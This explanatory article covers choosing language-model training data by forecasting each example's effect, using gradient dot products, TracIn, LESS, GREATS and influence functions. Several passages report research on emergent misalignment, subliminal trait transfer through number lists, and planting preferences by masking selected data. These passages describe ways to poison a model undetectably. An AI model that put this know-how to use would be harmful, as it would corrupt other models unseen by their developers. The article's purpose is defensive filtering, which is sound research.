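# Choosing training data by forecasting its effect on the model

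## Deciding what to train on by predicting what it will teach

Developers mostly choose a language model's training data by its content. They run keyword lists and classifiers over candidate text and remove whatever looks toxic, false or badly written. Other methods estimate how training on each example would change the model. Developers using these methods leave out an innocent-looking conversation if they predict it would make the model more likely to deceive people, and they can keep an example that looks bad if they predict it would do no harm. Nobody has yet settled whether choosing data this way can keep out bad lessons without also keeping out useful ones.

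### How a model learns from an example

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, usually written θ. It takes in some text and puts out a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss on a training example measures how badly the model predicted the text in it: the less probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, the higher the loss. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives how steeply the loss rises as that parameter grows. A gradient step moves every parameter a small distance the other way:

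new θ = old θ − η × (sum of the gradients of the examples in the batch)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Training repeats this step on batch after batch. Within a single step, each example's share of the change is easy to see, because in this simplest form of training the gradients add up. It is not easy to see over a whole run, because how an example changes the model depends on where earlier examples left it, and later examples can strengthen or undo that change.

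Developers first train a model on a huge body of general text. In supervised fine-tuning, they then train it on a smaller set of prompts paired with answers they want it to imitate. Most forecasting experiments use this stage because the runs are short enough to repeat many times. To reduce the computation further, researchers often use low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze the original parameters, add the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and train only the thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million. The gradients shrink by the same factor, which helps researchers who must compute and store one for every candidate example.

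### The quantity to forecast

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out a notation that covers most of the field. Take a pool of n candidate examples and give each a weight wᵢ, which multiplies that example's loss during training. A weight of 1 is ordinary training, a weight of 0 leaves the example out, and values in between weaken it. The learning algorithm A turns the list of weights w into a trained model. Everything else about the run, such as the architecture and the learning rate, sits inside A. A measurement φ then turns the trained model into one number, the target measure. It might be the loss on a set of test questions, or the share of answers that a judge marks as malicious. Chaining the two gives a function from weights to behaviour:

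f(w) = φ(A(w))

The effect of example i is f with every weight at 1 minus f with wᵢ set to 0 and the other weights unchanged. If φ counts misbehaviour and this difference is positive, the example teaches misbehaviour. An estimate of this difference is a counterfactual forecast. Many methods estimate a closely related quantity, the example's influence, which is the change in the target measure per unit of extra weight.

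For linear regression, f has an exact formula, but for a neural network the only sure way to find its value is to train the model again. Measuring 6,000 candidates one at a time would take 6,000 extra runs, and there are far too many possible groups of examples to test them all. The effects of individual examples also don't determine the effect of a group. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same examples can do almost nothing in one training set and implant hidden misbehaviour in another.

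The outcome of training also depends on chance. Two runs on identical data produce different models if the starting values or the order of the batches differ, and that difference can't be predicted from the data. Most methods therefore predict the average over many runs. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix every random choice and ask how one specific model would have turned out. The average is usually more useful for filtering data, because the run that matters hasn't happened yet.

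### From candidate pool to trained model

Admission is the decision to keep, reweight or drop a candidate before the model learns from it. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) go through all the stages on a small scale. They used a pool of 5,900 examples of bad career advice and the open model OLMo 3 7B with rank-32 adapters. Their target measure was the model's answers to 44 prompts, with ten answers per prompt. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 9, and answers graded below 3 counted as misaligned.

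To forecast the effect of each training example, Paulo and colleagues gave it a score by comparing its gradient with the gradient of the misaligned behaviour. An example scores high if learning from it should make misaligned answers more likely. They dropped the top-scoring 20%, then went back to the original model and trained it on the rest.

They checked the forecast by measuring the new model, which makes this a retraining test. Because results vary by chance, they trained twelve models on each filtered dataset, combining four sets of starting values with three orderings of the data. They also ran a random-removal control, in which they removed the same number of examples at random, because a drop in misbehaviour might otherwise only reflect a shorter training run. Random removal left the misalignment rate near 45%, while removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples brought it to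 about 40%.

Even with good forecasts, a filter can go wrong if its threshold removes too much data. Dropping enough of the pool will reduce almost any misbehaviour, but it will also reduce whatever else the model would have learned from that data. Tracking this loss of capability requires at least one more target measure, for the skill the data was meant to teach.

### Grading a whole set of forecasts

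A retraining test of this sort checks one removal. To grade all of a method's scores together, researchers mostly use the linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of one size (half the data, say).
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a chosen test example.
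3. For each subset, forecast that output by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by actual output and again by forecast, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation).

The result is 1 if the forecasts put the subsets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than guessing. The method's score is the average of these results over the test examples. The score is called "linear" because step 3 assumes that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. Park and colleagues estimate that computing the score requires training 100 to 500 models, so it is mostly measured on small ones.

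A good method can score low because of chance in training. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that chance divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of the variance due to chance to the variance due to the data, and R is the number of training runs per subset. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier, so even a perfect forecaster would reach only about 0.77 with the customary five runs per subset, and about 0.48 with one. In their two language tasks λ was 0.19 and 0.39, so the correlation shrinks only slightly.

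Even a high linear datamodeling score cannot replace a test that retrains the model without the examples a filter would remove. The score is a rank correlation, which, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, does not test whether the predicted changes have the right magnitude. A developer who wants misbehaviour below 1% needs the magnitude. The score is also measured on random subsets, which hardly ever exclude just the examples with the most extreme attribution scores, the ones a filter removes.

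### Why reading the data may not be enough

All this takes much more work than using a filter that sorts examples by content, regardless of how they would affect the model. The case for the extra work rests largely on two discoveries from 2025.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing security holes that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's group named this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour after training on data with a narrow flaw.

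The effect is real but inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting results and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Large models do seem more susceptible. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than blatantly wrong advice, and subtle errors are the ones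 content filters are most likely to miss.

Still, insecure code has a visible flaw, and a competent scanner would flag much of it, but the scanner can't detect what the code will teach a model. Betley's group also built a version of the dataset in which the user says the insecure code is for teaching. The assistant's answers stayed the same, but models trained on this version did not show the broad misbehaviour. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the gradients from the two versions and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. Giordani subtracted the average gradient first, which tends to make any two groups look opposed, so the result more safely supports only the weaker conclusion that the gradients differ. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that a GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version does misbehave when the test prompt also mentions an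 educational purpose. The two versions therefore teach different things, neither quite harmless, and a filter that looked only at the code would treat them as the same.

The other discovery, subliminal learning, gives a content filter even less to detect. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a model with some trait (the teacher) generates data unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers, a second model (the student) trained on the data picks up the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher to love cats, had it continue number sequences, and kept only the replies made up entirely of numbers. After training on 100,000 such examples, students named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, up from 8%. When the teacher was instructed to hate cats, the figure was 39%, so students picked up the topic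 more reliably than the attitude. Hughes (2026) reported in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that worse traits, including violent tendencies, can pass the same way.

The transfer works only if teacher and student start from the same base model. This is a reason to doubt any filter that examines only the text, because the same list of numbers teaches the trait to one model and not to another. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested content screening on data of this type in *From Data to Behavior*. One dataset raised a model's rate of naming Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%, but neither keyword screening nor GPT-4o found anything in it.

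A preliminary experiment in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) used no teacher. The training data was uniformly random numbers from an ordinary random-number generator. Long and Paulo chose 27% of the numbers by their estimated influence and masked them, which means setting the weight of those tokens to 0 in the loss. The share of answers in which a small Llama model named the elephant as its favourite animal rose from 17% to 80%, though no person or machine could have found elephants by reading the data. Masking 27% at random instead left the share about the same.

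These are laboratory setups, and ordinary training data mixes many sources. But the condition of a shared base model can also arise in practice, when a developer trains a model on text that an earlier copy of it wrote.

### Forecasts before training and scores after a trial run

To get their 80%, Long and Paulo first trained a model on all the random numbers, computed the scores from that model, and then started again with the mask. These are trial-run scores, because someone has to train on the candidates before using the scores to choose which ones to leave out. A forecast before training needs only the candidates and a model that has not yet learned from them.

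In this literature, "predictive" does not always mean that a forecast is made before training. Ilyas and Engstrom call their subject "predictive data attribution", but their method works backwards through a completed training run. Paulo and colleagues also took their scores from a model that the bad advice had already misaligned. Other methods do make their forecasts before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the dataset and estimate the probability of each kind of failure. Wang and Xu's group add the average internal activations that the dataset produces to those of the untouched model and observe how its answers change. Other researchers use persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that track a character trait.

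Forecasts can be much less accurate without the trial run. When Long and Paulo repeated their experiment with scores from the released model, the elephant rate rose only to between 25% and 28%. Those scores worked better for lowering the rate, since masking the numbers they marked as favouring elephants still reduced it to 3%. On the Reagan data, the activation method forecast 22% but training produced 98.4%, and on a companion dataset about New York City it forecast a rise but the rate collapsed. Part of the problem may be that a method that looks only at the starting model has to predict behaviour that emerges later in training. In one large model that Schreiber and Goldstein followed through fine-tuning, misalignment appeared only after step 8 of 40, by which point the model had learned over 90% of the coding task.

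However, a trial run requires training twice and creates the model the filter is meant to prevent, if only in the laboratory. This is tolerable for an hour-long fine-tuning job, but it would be far too expensive for the initial training of a large model unless scores from a small or early run carry over to the real one. They carry over in part. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one model help to filter data for another, but less well than the second model's own scores. In Long and Paulo's experiment, the best numbers to mask changed even between two runs of the same recipe.

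## Looking one training step ahead

The forecast that takes the least compute covers a single gradient step on one example. It needs only two gradients from the current model, one of the loss on that example and one of the target measure.

Call the example's gradient g and the target measure's gradient ∇φ. Each entry of ∇φ is the slope of φ along one parameter. When the parameters move a short distance, φ changes by about slope times distance, added up over all the parameters. This sum is a dot product:

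change in φ ≈ ∇φ · (new θ − old θ)

A step on the example alone moves the parameters by −ηg, which gives

forecast change in φ = −η (∇φ · g)

If φ measures misbehaviour, a negative dot product of g and ∇φ is a bad sign. Training moves the parameters against g, so when g and ∇φ point in opposite directions, it moves them towards more misbehaviour.

The formula treats the slopes as constant during the move, so it holds only for small steps. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked it on a network with 240,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the forecast change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change.

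The target measure must also have a gradient. The loss on a set of test questions has one, but a judge's grade does not, because the judge receives only finished text. Paulo and colleagues therefore took the misaligned model's answers, subtracted the question's average grade from each answer's grade, and used the result to weight that answer's gradient. Good and bad answers counted in opposite directions, and whatever they had in common, such as being in English, mostly cancelled out. This works only with a model that sometimes misbehaves. The original model almost never did, so a developer who wants the forecast before training would have to get examples of misbehaviour from somewhere else.

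### Three examples and a threshold

Suppose a model has two parameters and the learning rate is 0.1. Misbehaviour has gradient (1, 0), so it rises with the first parameter. The capability loss, which is lower when the model is more skilled, has gradient (0, 1). The pool holds three candidates:

| Example | Gradient | Movement of the parameters | Change in misbehaviour | Change in capability loss |
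|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 0) | (+0.3, 0) | +0.3 | 0 |
| B | (0, 2) | (0, −0.2) | 0 | −0.2 |
| C | (−1, 2) | (+0.1, −0.2) | +0.1 | −0.2 |

For C, the dot product with the misbehaviour gradient is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −1, and multiplying by −0.1 gives +0.1. The dot product with the capability gradient is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 2, and the same multiplication gives −0.2.

If the developer drops every example forecast to raise misbehaviour by more than 0.05, A and C are both removed. Dropping A gives up no capability gain, but dropping C gives up half of the 0.4 reduction in capability loss that B and C would have produced together. A threshold of 0.15 would keep the whole reduction but allow misbehaviour to rise by 0.1. Giving C a weight of one half would halve both of its effects. No weight can keep C's useful lesson and remove the harmful one, because the weight multiplies the whole gradient.

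The misbehaviour forecast alone would not reveal this loss, because an example with gradient (−1, 0) would get the same score as C but teach nothing useful. To tell them apart, the developer also has to compute the capability forecast.

### Differentiating through a virtual step

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, reached the same dot product by another route. At each point in training, their program does the following:

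1. It gives each example i in the batch a weight εᵢ, initially 0, and writes the parameters after a step as a function of those weights: θ̂ = θ − η × (sum of εᵢgᵢ).
2. It measures the loss of this virtual model on a small set of trusted examples and differentiates that loss with respect to each weight.
3. It flips the signs of the derivatives, sets any negative results to 0, and scales the rest so that they add up to 1.
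4. It returns to the original θ and takes the real step with these weights.

Differentiating through the update, with all the weights at 0, gives the same forecast as the dot product. By the chain rule, the derivative for example i is the slope of the loss, ∇φ, times the rate at which the parameters move as εᵢ grows, which is −ηgᵢ. At zero weights the virtual model is the current model, so the derivative is −η(∇φ · gᵢ).

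The third step makes the choice of target important. If misbehaviour is the only target, all three examples in the table get a weight of 0, even the harmless B, which does nothing to reduce misbehaviour. If the target is misbehaviour plus capability loss, its gradient is (1, 1), and the weights are 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C.

Ren and colleagues tested their method on images with wrong labels, using about three times the computation of ordinary training. With random label errors at a rate of 40%, ordinary training reached 68.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their method reached 86.9% with the help of 1,000 correctly labelled images. But weighting the training examples at random, then training further on those 1,000 images, reached 86.6%, so the lookahead contributed very little. It contributed more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where their method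 reached 61.3% and the random weighting with extra training reached 58.5%.

### Adding up the steps of a run

An example usually takes part in many steps. In the method that Garima and colleagues call TracIn, its score is the sum of its forecasts over all the steps that used it. In a batch of b examples, each one gets credit for its own dot product divided by b. Computing this exactly would mean keeping the model from every step, so in practice they use a few saved models, called checkpoints:

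score = sum over checkpoints of η (∇φ · g), with both gradients computed at that checkpoint

There is no minus sign here, so a positive score means that the example lowers φ.

The choice of checkpoints matters because a model learns different things at different times. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and used the scores to find them. Scores from the 30th checkpoint found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while scores from the 150th found more of the mislabelled trucks. Late checkpoints are less informative because the gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened. In their digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists the reliance on selected checkpoints as a possible source of error.

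TracIn divides the credit for a completed training run among the examples used in it. It does not estimate how the run would have gone without a given example, and the two measures can differ a lot when the data contains copies. If a harmful example appears twice, removing one copy and retraining may change nothing, so a method that estimates the effect of single removals may score both copies near zero. TracIn gives each copy its share of the credit, which is more useful for a filter that should remove both.

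The formula can also score examples that the run never used. Each score then approximates the effect the example would have had if training had included it at each checkpoint. A developer can therefore train briefly on a small sample and use the checkpoints to score the rest of the pool.

### Adapting the forecast to language models

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) did this in *LESS* to choose fine-tuning data for language models. They had about 270,000 candidate examples and a few sample questions from each skill they wanted to teach. They trained Llama-2-7B with low-rank adapters on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, saving a checkpoint after each. They then scored every candidate and used the top 5% as the training set.

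The basic formula needed changes to work here. It assumes that each training step moves the parameters by −ηg, but developers usually fine-tune language models with an optimiser called Adam. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's recent gradients and another of their squares, and it moves the parameter in proportion to the first divided by the square root of the second. Parameters with small but steady gradients therefore move much further than they would under plain gradient descent. Xia and colleagues replaced g with the move that Adam would make, which requires running averages that exist only after some training.

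The plain dot product also favours short examples. The loss on an answer is averaged over its tokens, and the average of many token gradients tends to be smaller than the average of a few. Short answers therefore tend to have larger gradients and more extreme scores, and selecting by those scores led to clearly worse models. Xia and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. It also helps with a second problem. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that a few outliers have very large gradients, so the dot product overstates their influence.

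The cosine no longer forecasts how much the target measure will change, which is a drawback for a filter. In the table, A has a cosine of −1 with the misbehaviour gradient, but so would an example with gradient (−0.01, 0), whose forecast effect is 300 times smaller. C scores only −0.45, because most of its gradient points towards capability. A developer can use the cosine to rank candidates, but can't compare it with a limit such as 0.05 on the rise in misbehaviour.

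The last change saves memory. Even with adapters, each gradient had up to about 140 million entries. Xia and colleagues multiplied each one by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s, which shrank it to 8,192 numbers. Such projections roughly preserve dot products because their errors mostly cancel. Storing the projected gradients for the whole pool at four checkpoints took 17.7 GB, and computing them took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

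The model trained on the selected 5% averaged 49.3 across three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for a random 5%. With one checkpoint instead of four, it scored 47.8.

### Choosing within each batch

All these scores ignore interactions between examples. Suppose the capability loss in the table is half the square of the second parameter, which is currently 1. Its slope there is 1, as before, but the slope falls as the parameter falls. B and C each have a forecast of −0.2, so together they are forecast to lower the loss by 0.4. Training on both moves the parameter from 1 to 0.6, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.18, a drop of only 0.32. The examples' effects partly overlap, because once one has lowered the parameter, the other lowers the loss by less.

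*GREATS* (Wang, Wu et al., 2024) accounts for this overlap when selecting examples. At every training step it draws a batch, scores each example by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient on a few validation questions, and picks the highest-scoring one. It then lowers the other examples' scores according to how much they overlap with that pick, and repeats until it has chosen half the batch. The exact correction involves the curvature matrix, but the simplified version subtracts only η² times the dot product of the two examples' gradients. After B is picked, C's score drops from 0.2 to 0.16, because the dot product of their gradients is 4. The estimated total is then 0.36, closer to the true 0.32.

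Computing a separate gradient for every example would make training almost 20 times slower. GREATS avoids this with a shortcut that finds the dot product of two examples' gradients without building the full gradients. In a simple linear layer, an example's gradient is the product of two much shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the error signal at its outputs. The dot product of two gradients therefore equals the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the error signals. With this shortcut, a small GPT model trained on 71.3 examples per second, compared with 76.2 without any selection. The shortcut assumes plain gradient descent and does not extend directly to Adam.

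Llama-2-7B averaged 54.2% accuracy on nine subjects of the MMLU knowledge test when trained with GREATS, which used five validation examples per subject, compared with 50.4% after ordinary training on the full batches.

### How the methods hold up in recent tests

On newer models the advantage has mostly shrunk. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared ways of choosing 5% of the LESS pool. Their scores are averages over the same three benchmarks that Xia and colleagues used:

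| Model | No fine-tuning | Random 5% | 5% chosen by LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.7 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 30.6 | 28.8 | 33.5 |

He et al. took some of these figures from an earlier paper, so small differences mean little. LESS clearly helped only the weakest model. On the other two it did about as well as random selection, although better selections from the pool were possible. Their own method, TRACE, takes one training step on the sample questions and picks the examples whose internal activations change most similarly. It reached 68.4 on Llama-3.1-8B and 70.7 on Qwen-2.5-7B. He et al. point out that LESS selects examples to lower the loss on the sample questions, which does not always improve the answers.

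GREATS has kept a small lead over ordinary training. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with each selector keeping 64 of the 128 examples in every batch. GREATS averaged 54.6, compared with 54.2 for the full batches and 52.6 for random selection. But UDS, a method from *Utility-Diversity Aware Online Batch Selection for LLM Supervised Fine-tuning* (2025), reached 56.0 without forecasting. It selects examples based on the model's outputs and how varied the examples are.

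The best result, 56.5, came from the group's own selector, LOOM. It compares each example's gradient with the average gradient of the other examples in the batch, so it needs no validation questions. If the average included the example itself, the noisiest examples would score well just for resembling themselves. This is a good way to find mislabelled data when most labels are right. Examples with deliberately corrupted labels were less than a fifth as common in LOOM's selection as in the full data. LOOM seems much less suited to filtering out examples that teach misaligned behaviour. In a pool made up mostly of bad advice, the bad examples would have similar gradients and score well, so a separate measure of misbehaviour would be needed to screen them out.

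These tests measured useful skills. For misbehaviour, the best evidence that simple gradient comparisons work comes from Paulo and colleagues. They used cosine similarity with 256 random projections per module, at the last checkpoint only. When they filtered bad advice and retrained, their method did almost as well as one that corrects for curvature, and it was much faster.

### Where a single step misleads

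Choosing the step that lowers the loss most right away can lead to a higher loss later in training. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with learning rates in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They simulated a problem with 1,000 parameters and noisy gradients. A schedule that always used the settings that would lower the loss most on the next step ended with a loss of 63.9, while a schedule tuned for the loss after 250 steps ended at 4.25.

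The loss in this problem was steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Noise kept the parameters bouncing along the steep directions. Cutting the learning rate reduced the bouncing and lowered the loss at once, so the short-sighted schedule cut the rate early. After that, the steps were too small to make much progress along the flat directions, where most of the remaining gains lay. Wu and colleagues call this short-horizon bias and showed that it requires both noise and uneven curvature, both of which are usually present in neural network training.

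The weight on an example acts partly like a learning rate, since it scales the step. This is one reason Ren and colleagues scale their weights to add up to 1. That fixes the size of the overall step but does not remove the bias in choosing between examples. A useful or harmful effect that builds up slowly over hundreds of steps may look negligible in each of them.

Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) make a related argument about data in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Two selections can improve the current task equally but leave the model with different parameters, one set worse for learning the next task. In the table, for example, B and C lower the capability loss equally, but only C moves the first parameter. In a simplified experiment with several training stages, choosing examples by gradient gave the best score on the current stage, 62.4 against 58.2 for random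 selection. It also nearly doubled forgetting of earlier stages, from 4.8 to 9.4 points, and slowed learning on the next stage. The paper describes the set-up only briefly, so the argument is more convincing than the numbers.

A forecast also depends on what the model has already learned. With the curved capability loss from earlier, a first step on B has a forecast of −0.2. If B's gradient stayed the same, five steps on B would bring the second parameter to 0, where the slope is 0 and a sixth step has no forecast benefit. A developer who scored B only at that point would call it useless, even though training on B had brought the parameter there. Summing over checkpoints reduces this problem. The sum also doesn't depend on the order in which a particular run used the examples, which Garima and colleagues consider an advantage because the next run will use a different order.

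Scoring too early can be just as bad. When Xia and colleagues skipped the warm-up and took gradients from the released Llama-2-7B, the selected data gave an average of 46.2, barely better than the 46.0 from random selection. That version also lacked the Adam correction, so the starting point may not explain the whole drop. Warming up on the whole pool instead of 5% of it raised the average from 49.3 to 50.5, but a warm-up that long is a full trial run.

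## Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the final model would differ if one training example had counted for slightly more. Unlike one-step forecasts, including those summed over checkpoints, it doesn't follow the model through training. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to find data points with an unusually large effect on a fitted model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

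### Deriving the formula

Let L(θ) be the total loss over all the training examples, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ* where L is lowest. At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction, so

∇L(θ*) = 0

Now give one example an extra weight ε, and call its own loss ℓ. Training then minimises L + εℓ, and the minimum moves to a new point θ(ε). The slope is zero there too:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0

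The left side stays at zero for every small ε, so its rate of change must also be zero. The first term changes because the minimum moves. Its rate of change at ε = 0 is H(dθ/dε), where H is the curvature matrix, which holds the second derivatives of L. The second term changes at the rate g, the example's gradient at θ*. Therefore

H(dθ/dε) + g = 0, or dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g

Multiplying by the slope of the target measure gives the influence:

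influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹g

Here the inverse curvature matrix replaces the learning rate η from the one-step forecast, −η(∇φ · g). H measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The parameters move until the gradient of the training loss balances the example's gradient, which takes a small move where the loss curves steeply and a large one where it is nearly flat.

Adding one full copy of an example corresponds to ε = 1, and removing one copy to ε = −1. If an example has an influence of +2 on misbehaviour, the formula forecasts that removing it will lower misbehaviour by 2.

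### The three examples again

Take examples A, B and C from the last section, with the same gradients for misbehaviour, (1, 0), and capability loss, (0, 1). Their own gradients don't add up to zero, so they can't be the whole training set. Think of them as candidates that a developer might add to the data of a model that has already trained to a minimum. Suppose the curvature matrix of that data is

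H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], with inverse H⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]

| Example | Gradient | Movement of the minimum, −H⁻¹g | Influence on misbehaviour | Influence on capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 0) | (+3, −3) | +3 | −3 |
| B | (0, 2) | (+2, −4) | +2 | −4 |
| C | (−1, 2) | (+3, −5) | +3 | −5 |

In the one-step forecast, B lowered the capability loss and did not change misbehaviour. Here it raises misbehaviour. B directly lowers only the second parameter, but because the off-diagonal entry of H is 1, the loss on the existing data then starts to slope downwards along the first parameter. Further training therefore raises the first parameter, which raises misbehaviour.

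A changes in the opposite way. It seemed to teach nothing useful, but now it lowers the capability loss by 3. Both changes come from a nearly flat direction in H, along which the first parameter rises by 1 as the second falls by about 1.6. The training loss curves only about a seventh as strongly in that direction as in the steepest one, so a push that points even partly that way moves the parameters far. In this example, moving in the flat direction increases both misbehaviour and skill.

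A developer who drops every example with a positive influence on misbehaviour would now drop all three, along with everything useful they teach. Comparing benefit with harm helps a little, since B lowers the capability loss by 2 for each unit of misbehaviour it adds, C by 1.67 and A by 1. Reweighting can help more. If A is already in the data, cutting its weight by two thirds and adding B lowers the capability loss by 2 without changing the forecast for misbehaviour. But the two effects on misbehaviour cancel only if the forecasts are accurate, and the forecasts depend on H⁻¹, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network.

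### The assumptions that networks break

The derivation assumes that training has brought the gradient to zero. Developers usually stop training earlier, to save computation or avoid overfitting. If they then remove an example and continue training, much of the change in the parameters comes from the extra training rather than from the removal.

The formula also needs the loss to have a single minimum and to curve upwards in every direction around it. But large networks have many sets of parameters that fit the training data equally well. In some directions the loss is completely flat, so H has no inverse and the classical formula is undefined, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out. Away from a minimum, the loss can also curve downwards, and the formula then moves the parameters the wrong way.

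In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) measured the accuracy of influence estimates on a network small enough for them to compute H exactly. They trained it on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and compared the influence ranking of training examples with the ranking from retraining. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds upward curvature in every direction, the rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Without weight decay, H had no inverse until they added a small correction, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

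The third assumption is that the change in weight is tiny, since the formula gives only the slope at ε = 0. This is reasonable for one example among millions, but much less so for a filter that drops a fifth of the pool, because H includes curvature from the dropped examples. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the error from this assumption rose sharply as they removed more examples.

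### Approximating the inverse for a language model

The curvature matrix of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. Researchers use a more manageable approximation instead.

The first change is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to each diagonal entry of the matrix. This limits how far the parameters can move in flat directions. With λ = 1, it also reduces the misbehaviour influences of A, B and C from 3, 2 and 3 to 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8. As λ grows, curvature matters less, until the ranking matches that of the plain dot product, in which B has no effect on misbehaviour. How harmful B looks therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

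Next, researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, G has no negative eigenvalues, so adding damping always makes it invertible.

That leaves the size of the matrix. The older LiSSA algorithm approaches the answer through repeated corrections, often thousands of them, and has to start again for every target measure. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a faster method, EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), on models with up to 52 billion parameters. It works as follows:

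1. Treat the layers as independent, so that G splits into one block per layer.
2. Run training text through the model, but compute the gradients for tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. For each layer, record the average product of every pair of inputs in one matrix, and the average product of every pair of error signals at the outputs in another.
3. Approximate the layer's block by the Kronecker product of the two matrices, in which every entry of one multiplies every entry of the other. This would be exact if the inputs and the error signals were independent.
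4. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices. Combined in pairs, they give a set of directions for the whole block.
5. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions, and use it as the curvature there. This is the eigenvalue correction, which makes up for some of the error from step 3.
6. Split the target's gradient into its components along these directions, and divide each component by its curvature plus λ.

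The influence is the negative of the dot product between the result and a candidate's gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have 281 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 16.8 million each. The fitting in steps 1 to 5 happens once per model. After that, the slow part is computing the candidates' gradients. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched samples of at least 10 million sequences. They compressed the targets' gradients so that a single pass through the data could handle many targets.

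They also left out the attention layers and counted influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, which hold most of the parameters. Anything a model learns mainly through attention would be missing from the scores.

### What the damped estimate answers

These repairs change the question that the formula answers. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with what happens when a network trains from scratch without one example, and traced the difference to five sources:

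- Retraining starts from the original starting values, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters.
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
- The original training had not converged.
- The formula treats the response to a change in weight as a straight line.
- The method for computing the inverse is approximate.

In every neural network they tried, the first three accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues therefore looked for a question to which the damped formula would be a good answer. They arrived at a modified training objective, which starts from the trained model and minimises

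(average change in the outputs on the training data) + ε × (loss on the example) + (λ/2) × (distance from the trained parameters)²

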